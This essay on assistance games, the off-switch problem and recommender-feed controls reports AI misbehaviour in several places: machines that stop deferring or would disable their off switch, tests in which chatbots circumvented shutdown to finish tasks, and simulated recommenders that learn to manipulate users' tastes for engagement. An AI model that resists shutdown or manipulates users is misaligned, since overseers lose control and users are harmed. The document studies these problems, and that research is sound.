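"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target. Its designer tests it on dirt and grass, penalises grass, and forgets about lava. The test environment contains no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written objective is therefore no evidence of how the designer feels about lava. When the robot meets some, it has good reason to treat its score for that square as unreliable.

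A machine that maximises the average over all these possibilities would ignore the uncertainty it had just worked out, so the researchers instead have it choose the path with the best worst case. In simple simulated maps with sensors for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. The method did less well when a classifier had already sorted every square into the terrain types the designer knew about.

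The clinic note and the angry claim from the ranking example show how this could work in a feed. The original weights gave the note 0.36 and the claim 0.78. Suppose the designers chose those weights by looking at posts like the note. For those posts, a formula that counts only likes, at 1.8 points each, would have worked just as well. It also gives the note 0.36, but it gives the claim only 0.14. A ranker that averages the two formulas still puts the claim first, at 0.46 to 0.36, but one that ranks posts by their worst-case score puts the note first, at 0.36 to 0.14.

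It would also demote a missing-child appeal that many people share but few like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, noting that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it would avoid lava. They suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. They also warn that the method cannot be expected to work unless the possibilities the machine considers include something close to the true objective.

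### Wrong answers

People do not always know or say what is good for them. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that should not offer a large red off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring for any belief and any pattern of human error. Rearranging their result gives a simple test. Asking beats acting when

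harm the person would stop > good the person would block

with each side weighted by its probability. In the second hotel example, a perfect Alice stops 0.5 units of harm, and there are 40.5 units of good that she could block. If she approves every good hotel but catches only half of the bad ones, asking still yields a gain of 0.25. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses 2% of the good ones, asking loses 0.31. When a machine is usually right, needless refusals do more damage than missed errors.

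The 1.2% limit is also stricter than it may look, because it assumes that Alice is as likely to misjudge a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. People presumably make more mistakes when the choice is close. Suppose that she flips a coin whenever the hotel's value lies between −5 and 5, and otherwise answers correctly. She is then wrong 5% of the time, about four times Neth's limit, but her mistakes lower the average payoff by only 0.125, and asking is still worth 40.375. *The Off-Switch Game* similarly assumes that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, although how often people are right when they override real systems is an empirical question.

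*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine that has to learn a person's tastes from her choices, as a real system would. In the running example, the machine estimates how much butter someone likes in risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. The paper proves that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, a machine with no uncertainty about her tastes never defers. If asking carries a penalty, such a machine does not defer even to someone who is always right.

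They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 imperfect choices. A version that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three versions that also estimated how wrong they might be sometimes deferred, with only small differences between them, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty was enough to produce some deference. A ranker with preset weights is like the first version because it doesn't estimate how wrong its weights might be.

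### Machines that avoid information

Asking is valuable because the answer might change the decision. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, but Neth points out that the proof assumes a decision-maker that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine would approximate it, and a machine that knows this can sometimes have reason to refuse free information. Some machines that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also have reason to refuse it, because the answer might be misleading.

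Neth objects to building only machines that fit the theorem, since many people are averse to risk and might want their machines to be cautious too. The worst-case planning in *Inverse Reward Design* is cautious in this way, and it falls outside the theorem because it does not maximise expected utility. In the hotel example, it gives booking a value of −40, and asking and doing nothing both a value of zero. If asking carries any penalty, Rob does nothing, which is safe but of little use in an assistant meant to book hotels.

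Neth's stronger objection is that even a machine that meets all of Good's conditions can value a person's answer without obeying it. Suppose that Alice is wrong 2% of the time and the confident Rob hears her refuse a hotel. By Rob's estimate, good hotels are so much more common than bad ones that there is still a 16% chance she wanted this one, and booking it has an expected value of about 2.8. If Rob can still decide after hearing her answer, it books the hotel anyway, so deference requires giving up that second choice.

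Rob's behaviour is reasonable if its estimate of the hotels is sound. But a designer who could be sure of that would need the off switch less. Neth argues that specifying the right starting probabilities is presumably as hard as specifying the right objective, the task that uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary. I think this criticism holds against any guarantee, though a designer can often give a sensible range for a quantity without knowing its value.

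### Private information

In the original game the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other does not. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. It knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, and the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

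| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

In this example, a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes runs code without asking. If the assistant always asks, the user can judge only by her version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. Averaged over both versions, always asking is worth 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code, which is worth 2.5 on average because the user refuses on version 1.0. This policy is worth 1.75 on average.

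One remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which type of code it has written. She can then decide correctly in every case, and the arrangement is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. Partial remedies are less dependable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user more exact knowledge of her version raises the value to the pair from 1 to 1.33 but makes the assistant ask less often. It now runs one type of code without asking, and asks only about the type where her extra knowledge prevents a crash. Measuring control by the number of questions would therefore wrongly suggest that informing the user had made matters worse.

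These results are less worrying than they sound if the payoffs capture everything the user cares about, because then she is better off when the machine doesn't ask her. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not capture everything. A trader might reasonably want to approve certain orders even when asking lowers expected profit.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case in which a robot does harm by not asking its operator. A warehouse robot can either carry out a planned grab from a high shelf or ask its operator first. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show damage. The operator cannot see the damage and puts its chance at 30%, so the grab is worth 49 to her on average and she would approve it if asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and change nothing else,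 so the robot goes ahead and brings down the stack.

If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a danger, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grab. The robot puts the chance that this operator is the kind who would object at one half, but asking would still save 320 on average after subtracting the cost of the question. Similarly, a trader learns more from a request for approval, and has more reason to look closely, when requests are rare than when she receives hundreds of routine ones.

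Tong also shows that the problem can fade with repetition, because after enough stacks topple, the operator raises her estimate of the danger and begins to intervene when asked. Learning this way is a poor option if a single accident could ruin the firm.

### A wrong model of the person

A machine can also misunderstand how people's choices relate to what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences and may disobey. The second robot can achieve more for the person, but errors in its model easily change both how much it achieves and how often it obeys. They find that including too many features in the model is safer than including too few. A robot whose model contains features the person does not care about errs towards obedience and still does better than one that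 obeys blindly.

For a feed, this suggests including well-being and diversity among the things a user might want, even if nobody can measure them well. Suppose the designers allow only for objectives made up of likes, comments and shares, and a user keeps hiding posts that score highly on all three. The recommender can treat her behaviour only as error, and the more such posts she hides, the less weight it gives her next instruction.

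*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which a programmer's mistake in the possible reward functions removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. In a simple version, Rob's estimate of the hotel's value to Alice runs from 1 to 99. Rob gives no probability to a loss, so it treats every refusal as a mistake. Carey argues for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly. That would be a return to something like the programmer's rule. In a system that cannot interfere with its switch, such a rule is easy to implement and does not depend on the machine's beliefs. Uncertainty about the objective is still useful there for deciding when to ask, but the power to stop the system should not depend on it.

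### Fully updated deference

A machine that is uncertain about its objective has reason to defer only while it can still learn from people. Suppose Rob's estimate stays centred on 40 but narrows as it learns. When the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 0.5 more than booking. At −5 to 85 the advantage falls to 0.14, and at 0 to 80 it disappears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it learns nothing new from an order to stop, so it behaves as if its objective were fixed, even if it is still uncertain.

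If the true objective was not among the possibilities a machine started with, more data can make it confident in the best of several wrong ones, and it stops deferring while people still need it to. A feed would reach that point sooner than a household robot because it collects so many clicks. Defenders can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want has no need to ask, but I find this convincing only when the true objective was among the starting possibilities. They can also reply that there will usually be more to learn, since tastes change and new situations arise.

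In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from one of them and then decide for itself.

Repeated decisions can also give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. If Rob expects to make a hundred bookings and is switched off over the first, it loses the chance to be useful in the other 99, so it may do better to drop that hotel and stay on. A button that rejects one proposal without ending the session removes much of the conflict, because Alice can then keep the off switch for when she wants Rob to stop altogether. The "hide this post" button on a feed already lets users reject one post without turning off the feed.

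### What a recommender would make of a click

A recommender built as an assistance game would treat a click as evidence about what the user wants, but some clicks provide no such evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under two different goals, watching it cannot make an observer certain which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes.

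Suppose a user opens several angry political posts. She may enjoy political argument, or she may only want to check a rumour about her town. If both kinds of user would open the same posts, her clicks give the recommender no evidence of which kind she is, however many posts she opens. Pressing the "show me less" button does give evidence. If users checking a rumour press it on 5% of such posts and users who enjoy argument press it on 1%, a single press moves the odds that she is checking a rumour from even to five to one. In X's ranker, by contrast, enough clicks can outweigh the press.

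The recommender could also ask her whether she enjoys argument. Suppose that each further post is worth 1 to her if she does and −2 if she does not, and that the two are equally likely. Each post is then worth −0.5 on average, so without more information the recommender would leave them out. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can show the posts only if she enjoys them, which is worth 0.5 per post on average. If the question annoys her as much as 20 good posts please her, the expected benefit makes up for the annoyance after 40 posts. Such a recommender would rarely ask, and would ask about kinds of posts rather than single ones.

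Benavoli and colleagues show that in an assistance game the person generally does best to answer honestly, because the machine's only objective is hers. A user who suspects that the platform wants her attention for its advertisers lacks that assurance. The original definition also treats θ as fixed, but a feed may change what its users like. A recommender that earns its payoff by satisfying preferences would then gain by making them easier to satisfy. Finally, the game includes only one human, so the politician wronged by the angry claim has no move and no share in the payoff.

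The evidence for assistance games consists of proofs, simulations and small experiments, and none of the studies discussed here describes a commercial recommender or trading program built as an assistance game. X's published ranker isn't one, because its weights are preset. Chatbots come somewhat closer. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then adjust the chatbot to score well by that model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that people must choose even when they cannot compare the answers. They may then choose differently the next time, which makes them appear irrational and weakens the machine's reason to defer to them.

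The same work cites tests in which several leading chatbot models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. It proposes giving a shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. A machine built that way would stop when told to, even if it had no doubt about its objective.

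## Can users correct a recommender with the controls they are given?

Users of existing feeds have to correct the ranker with the controls the platform provides. The most familiar controls are buttons on individual posts, such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" on YouTube. Instagram has added a list of topics that users can edit. Threads, YouTube and X have tested or promised feeds that respond to requests in ordinary language. In the European Union, the largest platforms must offer a feed that does not profile the user.

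Few people use most of these controls. Some cannot find them, some have tried them without much effect, and some presumably don't want to change anything. Moving a button to a better place would help people who cannot find it, but not those who have already tried it without success.

### How viewing time can outweigh a button

Suppose a user wants to get away from weight-loss videos. She still watches most of each one that appears, and she presses "Not interested" on one in twenty. Suppose also that the feed scores each video by

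score = 4 × (share of the video she is likely to watch) − 6 × (chance that she presses "Not interested")

She typically watches 80% of a weight-loss video. She watches 50% of a gardening video and never presses the button on one.

| Scoring rule | Weight-loss video | Gardening video |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Weight on the button raised from 6 to 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Viewing time removed | −0.3 | 0 |

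Under the original rule, pressing the button subtracts more points than a complete viewing adds. The weight-loss video still comes first because she watches many such videos and objects to few. She would have to press the button on more than one in five of them to put gardening ahead. The platform could get the same result by changing either weight, but she has no access to them.

The ranker also has to infer what she objects to, because she presses the same button whether she dislikes one video, the person who made it or the whole topic.

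### What the YouTube buttons do

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the first large test of such buttons. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video YouTube recommended to them. Pressing it triggered one of four YouTube controls, depending on the volunteer's group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* adds that the button did nothing for a comparison group, and that the researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos from about 568 million recommendations.

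Of YouTube's controls, "Don't recommend channel" led to later recommendations that were least like the rejected videos. But 39.3% of participants noticed no change in their recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the buttons in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts that simulated users. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. Afterwards, the topic made up between 20% and 37% of the top ten recommendations on the accounts' homepages. Each account then used a single method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations.

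| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos watched earlier | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

"Don't recommend channel" made the rejected channels almost disappear, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video while it plays. However, the researchers measured these while the accounts were watching a video on the unwanted topic, so YouTube had some reason to suggest similar ones.

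The two studies disagree about which button is best. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers could press the button on any topic and may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. In their own study, the accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched nothing while doing so. The 88% figure for those accounts is therefore closer to an upper limit, the result for someone who rejects every unwanted video and never watches one. Mozilla's volunteers had ordinary habits, so their results are a better guide to what most people can expect.

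### Watching and pressing on TikTok

TikTok's main feed, "For You", relies heavily on what people watch. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, separates the effect of watching from that of pressing buttons more carefully. It gave simulated users of the mobile app an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting accounts and 38% for fitness accounts. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting 1.5% each.

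The researchers then copied the accounts by recording the data that the app had sent to TikTok and sending it again from new accounts. This gave several accounts the same viewing history. The copies could then behave differently, and any later difference between their feeds would come mostly from their behavior.

In a preliminary test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations for copies of an account that kept watching them. The share was 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested", and the latter was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. In the main experiment of 15 runs, five for each topic, the "Not interested" button reduced recommendations on the topic clearly more than skipping did in ten runs, with no clear difference in the other five.

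The accounts that used the button had watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so a press must have counted for more than the view just before it. This fits the invented score, which would fall to −2.8 for a user who objected to every weight-loss video. Views can still outweigh presses overall if they are far more common.

Kaplan and colleagues also looked at what happens when a user stops rejecting a topic. Some accounts went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos, while others with the same history kept rejecting it. The topic counted as having come back if the account that returned to it saw significantly more of it than its counterpart did. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had rejected the topic by skipping, and in five when they had used "Not interested".

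Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who returns to cooking videos has probably changed her mind and should be shown more, but someone who swore off betting videos and then watches one late at night may not want any more. Viewing time cannot distinguish these cases. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires people merely have and desires they endorse on reflection, and argues that rankers frustrate the endorsed desires by relying on behaviour that reveals little about them. A block that stayed in place until the user lifted it would leave the decision to her.

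These audits go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. Watching a video now had the strongest effect on the feed, and the effect was stronger when the account watched for longer or several times. Data obtained under EU privacy law also suggested that TikTok may disregard the deliberate actions of simulated users in some set-ups. If so, an audit could underestimate the effect of the same actions by a real person. None of these studies covers Instagram.

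### The European Commission's case against TikTok

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a press release of 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the feed violates the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission is concerned that people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them, which can harm their mental health.

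According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, regulators think TikTok's "Not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. They also think TikTok's measures to vary the feed do too little to reduce repetition. They suggest that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

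The audit by Kaplan and colleagues does not contradict this, because its simulated users pressed the button far more consistently than a person would. It suggests that the button works for the few people who use it persistently.

Two of the suggested changes would alter the objective, like the last two rows of the weight-loss table. Making a button easier to reach only helps if the ranker gives it enough weight, so the regulators' remedy for a weak control is partly to improve the objective. Removing viewing time could promote angry posts, which attract many likes, comments and shares, because the feed would depend more on those signals unless TikTok changed its other weights.

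The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that a senior EU official admitted the case was aimed at TikTok's engagement-based business model. It also reports that the EU had told the company in February to change "addictive design" features such as notifications. TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control", in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

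### Hidden controls and unwanted ones

Liu and colleagues also surveyed adult YouTube users in the United States and found that many didn't know about the most effective control. After adjusting the answers to match the age and sex of American users as a whole, they estimated that 94% knew about the "Dislike" button, which had fairly little effect in the audit. Only 56% knew about "Not interested", which had the most effect, and 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". On TikTok, users reach "Not interested" by holding a finger on the video or opening the "Share" menu, which is an unintuitive place for a control that rejects a video.

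Among people who knew about YouTube's "Not interested" button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. This suggests that, at least among people who get unwanted recommendations, not knowing about the button is a bigger obstacle than not caring enough to use it. They rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 and that of "Don't recommend channel" 4.1, whereas the audit found "Not interested" more effective. It is easier to check whether a channel has gone than to notice that a topic has become less common.

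Platform staff describe much lower use. At most of the companies in the workshop Cunningham and colleagues report on, no more than a few percent of users actively adjust the ranking, apart from following accounts. Both findings can be right, because the survey asked whether people had ever pressed a button. One platform increased participation up to tenfold through measures such as showing the control on every post, which means most of the people who would use the control had not been using it.

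Meta has better evidence about what people want, although it concerns the display of like counts and not the ranking. When users had to turn on a setting to hide the counts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The 0.72% figure greatly understates how many people will accept hidden counts, and the 35% includes people who never looked for the setting. But 65% turned the counts back on, so most users evidently wanted them.

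Low use of a control does not necessarily mean that users prefer the existing feed, though some might keep it even if the settings were easier to reach.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act gives users a more drastic option. It requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. A chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows meets this requirement.

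Viewing time cannot outweigh this choice, because the feed no longer uses it. But the user has to give up all personalisation to get rid of the part she dislikes. Someone shown too many weight-loss videos would also lose the gardening videos the ranker had found for her from accounts she doesn't follow.

A user also has to be able to find the option and keep it. In *How to train your algorithm*, Leech describes the chronological feeds on large platforms as almost hidden and never the default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the profiled feed after they chose the non-profiled one. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose, and to preserve their choice when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

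Few users have opted out of ranked feeds where figures exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Twitter from 2022 in which between 1% and 10% of users did so. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said that people use the app a lot less when the company makes the chronological feed the default. They may like the chronological feed less, or find it easier to put down. Either way, the drop in use gives Instagram a reason to keep the option hard to find.

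### Asking for a different feed

With plain-language requests, users can change part of a feed without losing the rest. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users the topics that its AI has selected for their Reels, the app's short videos, and lets them edit the list. Leech reports that it was available only in the United States at first. Unlike a button on a single post, the list helps people notice what the ranker has inferred about them. It is less useful to someone who wants calm political posts but not angry ones, since both are on the same topic.

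Threads, another Meta app, began testing "Dear Algo" in the same month. A user writes a post that begins with those words and asks for more or less of something. The effect is temporary, and the request is public if the user's profile is public, which may deter people who want to see fewer videos about gambling or dieting. YouTube was testing a chatbot for requests on its desktop site, and Elon Musk had promised that X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok. Meta did not say in its launch announcements how many people used its two tools or how much they changed a feed.

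A published method shows how such a request can become a ranking. Having a large language model read every post each time someone made a request would be far too slow, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, do most of the work in advance:

1. One language model writes requests of the kind that users might make, and another scores how well particular items fit them. For a system that recommends films, the researchers produced 220,000 of these judgments.
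2. The researchers train two further models to imitate the judgments. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other turns an item into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted fit.
3. The platform computes the lists for all its items beforehand.
4. When a user makes a request, the system computes one new list and uses it to predict the fit of every item.
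5. It adds the prediction to the usual score, as one more weighted signal:

new score = usual score + w × predicted fit

Because the prediction covers every item, a request can bring in posts that the ordinary system would have discarded before ranking began.

Suppose a user asks for calm posts about her town, and the system is again ranking the clinic note and the angry claim, with their usual scores of 0.36 and 0.78. Real lists are much longer, but if her request becomes the list (0.9, 0.1), the note (0.95, 0.45) and the claim (0.05, 0.55), the predicted fit is 0.90 for the note and 0.10 for the claim. With w at 0.5, the new scores are 0.81 for the note and 0.83 for the claim, so the claim still comes first. With w at 1, they are 1.26 and 0.88, and the note comes first. The predicted fit is the same in both cases, so a request can fail for the same reason as a button, although the researchers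 point out that a platform could let users set w themselves.

In their own tests, ranking the films separately by each score and then blending the two rankings worked better. They first simulated users who tried to turn their own recommendations into someone else's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap, and requests closed 30% to 45% of what remained.

They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and plain-language requests. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without. Ease of expressing what they wanted rose from 3.2 to 6.2, and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. Participants liked 16% of the recommendations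 with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not significant.

This is good evidence that film enthusiasts who are looking for something to watch can use such a tool. It is weaker evidence that requests would not reduce a platform's engagement, because a study of 19 people could easily miss a loss that mattered to a large company. The researchers also set w at 0.995, and a platform worried about watch time might choose a much lower value. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought that AI assistants might help users explain what they want, but wondered how platforms would get people to write whole sentences when so few will press a button.

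### Corrections that reach other people

Low use of controls is less of a problem if the platform also uses one person's objections to improve other people's feeds. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still used light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts others would dislike. According to Cunningham and colleagues, adding that prediction to the ranking raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

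It also gives those few people power over everyone else's feed. Some users report or reject posts to harm a rival or advance a cause, so platforms have limited how much these signals count or given each user a trust score.

Others coordinate to promote posts they think the ranker ranks too low. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The researchers also modeled when this can succeed, using a recommender that has only some of its users' ratings and fills in the rest from the strongest patterns. If a small group has unusual tastes, its pattern may be too weak for the recommender to detect, and its members get whatever is popular. Some of the majority can fix this by giving a niche item higher ratings than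 they think it deserves. The ratings must be high enough for the recommender to detect the pattern, but not so high that it classifies these users as members of the minority.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with data from the reading site Goodreads. They trained one recommender on readers' real histories and others on altered histories, in which 80% of the readers with mainstream tastes had added niche books to their shelves. Readers who liked the niche books received better recommendations, and overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so this is better evidence that the mechanism works than that such a campaign could succeed.

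Organisers usually mean these campaigns as a protest against the platform. In the model, however, a platform that wants engagement gains from them, because participants interact with more items than they otherwise would. The users do the work of correcting the ranker, and the platform doesn't have to change the weights.

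## Does switching a recommender off undo what it did?

A user who is tired of her ranked feed can switch to a chronological one. The ranker then stops choosing what she sees, but she keeps the tastes, opinions and followed accounts she picked up while using it. Switching undoes these effects only if they fade or she can reverse them. She also has to want to switch, and she may not if the ranked feed has changed her idea of a good post.

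### How a feed could gain by changing its users

Russell claims that a click-maximising feed will make people more predictable. This assumes that what people see changes their tastes, and that some tastes are more profitable to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two reasons for the second assumption. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

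Suppose a feed will show a user two posts, each calm or angry. At first she opens 50% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones. Seeing one angry post raises her chance of opening the next angry one to 80%. Real tastes presumably change more slowly, but the same arithmetic applies.

| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Calm | Angry | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
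| Angry | Calm | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Angry | Angry | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A ranker that maximises only the next click shows the user two calm posts. A ranker that maximises total clicks across both posts shows two angry ones, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first post but gains 0.3 on the second.

Such systems usually count later clicks at a discount, γ, between 0 and 1. The angry pair is then better when

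0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

or when γ is above about 0.67. If her new taste lasts and the feed has many more posts to show her, the threshold drops to 0.4.

Suppose she switches the ranker off. This works if her interest in angry posts falls back to 30%. If it stays at 80%, she will open the angry posts in her chronological feed too. She may not want to switch the ranker off, since a survey would have found that she preferred calm posts before she saw the first angry one and angry posts afterwards.

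### Which systems could learn to do this

A system can learn to accept an early loss only if its training rewards later results. Reinforcement learning does this by training a system through trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. X's published ranker does not account for anything after the current post, so it does not favour losing one click now to gain two later.

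A ranker with no foresight could still change her tastes by accident. If she had started out opening 55% of angry posts, the ranker would have shown her one because she was more likely to open it than the alternative, and her tastes would have shifted too.

Accounts differ on how common reinforcement learning is in real feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. These accounts can both be right if companies use it in parts of their systems but do most of the ranking with ordinary prediction.

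### Tampering in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to raise long-term engagement. To test for it, they imagine a world in which recommendations cannot affect the user's later preferences. If the same training would have produced a different recommendation in that world, the system is exploiting its influence over the user.

The researchers built a small recommender that made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, by which an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

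The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what she liked and the second quarter showing her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. It then showed her left-wing articles for the rest of the session and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist's opinions alone because it could not influence them.

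A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most popular source, earned about as much, so the owner would have lost little by using it. But training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy, and the engagement figures would not have revealed it.

Carroll and colleagues look for ways to detect and discourage such shifts before a platform launches a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how tastes would develop under the new system. They then compare the predicted tastes with two reference points, the tastes users started with and those they would have developed with a random feed. A recommender trained to respect both maximises

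E(current tastes) + a × E(initial tastes) + b × E(random-feed tastes)

where E is the engagement that the chosen items would get from someone with the tastes in brackets. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

The simulated users began with similar tastes. The researchers made choices more predictable for users with certain other tastes, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the value of users' choices, judged by each set of tastes.

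| Judged by | Next click only | Long-horizon | Next click only, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the one that optimized only for the next click. But users' new choices were worth nothing by the standards they had started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but few platforms would agree.

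These figures assume that the researchers know exactly how tastes change, which no platform does. When they had to rely on a model learned from data, the penalised system still scored much better. But the model overestimated the score of the manipulative system, a long-horizon recommender trained without the penalty. It put that system's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A reviewer could use such estimates to choose the safer of two recommenders, but not to certify that either was safe.

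Both simulations show that a learning system will find this strategy if it exists and increases the system's reward. They can't show that it exists for real people, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified.

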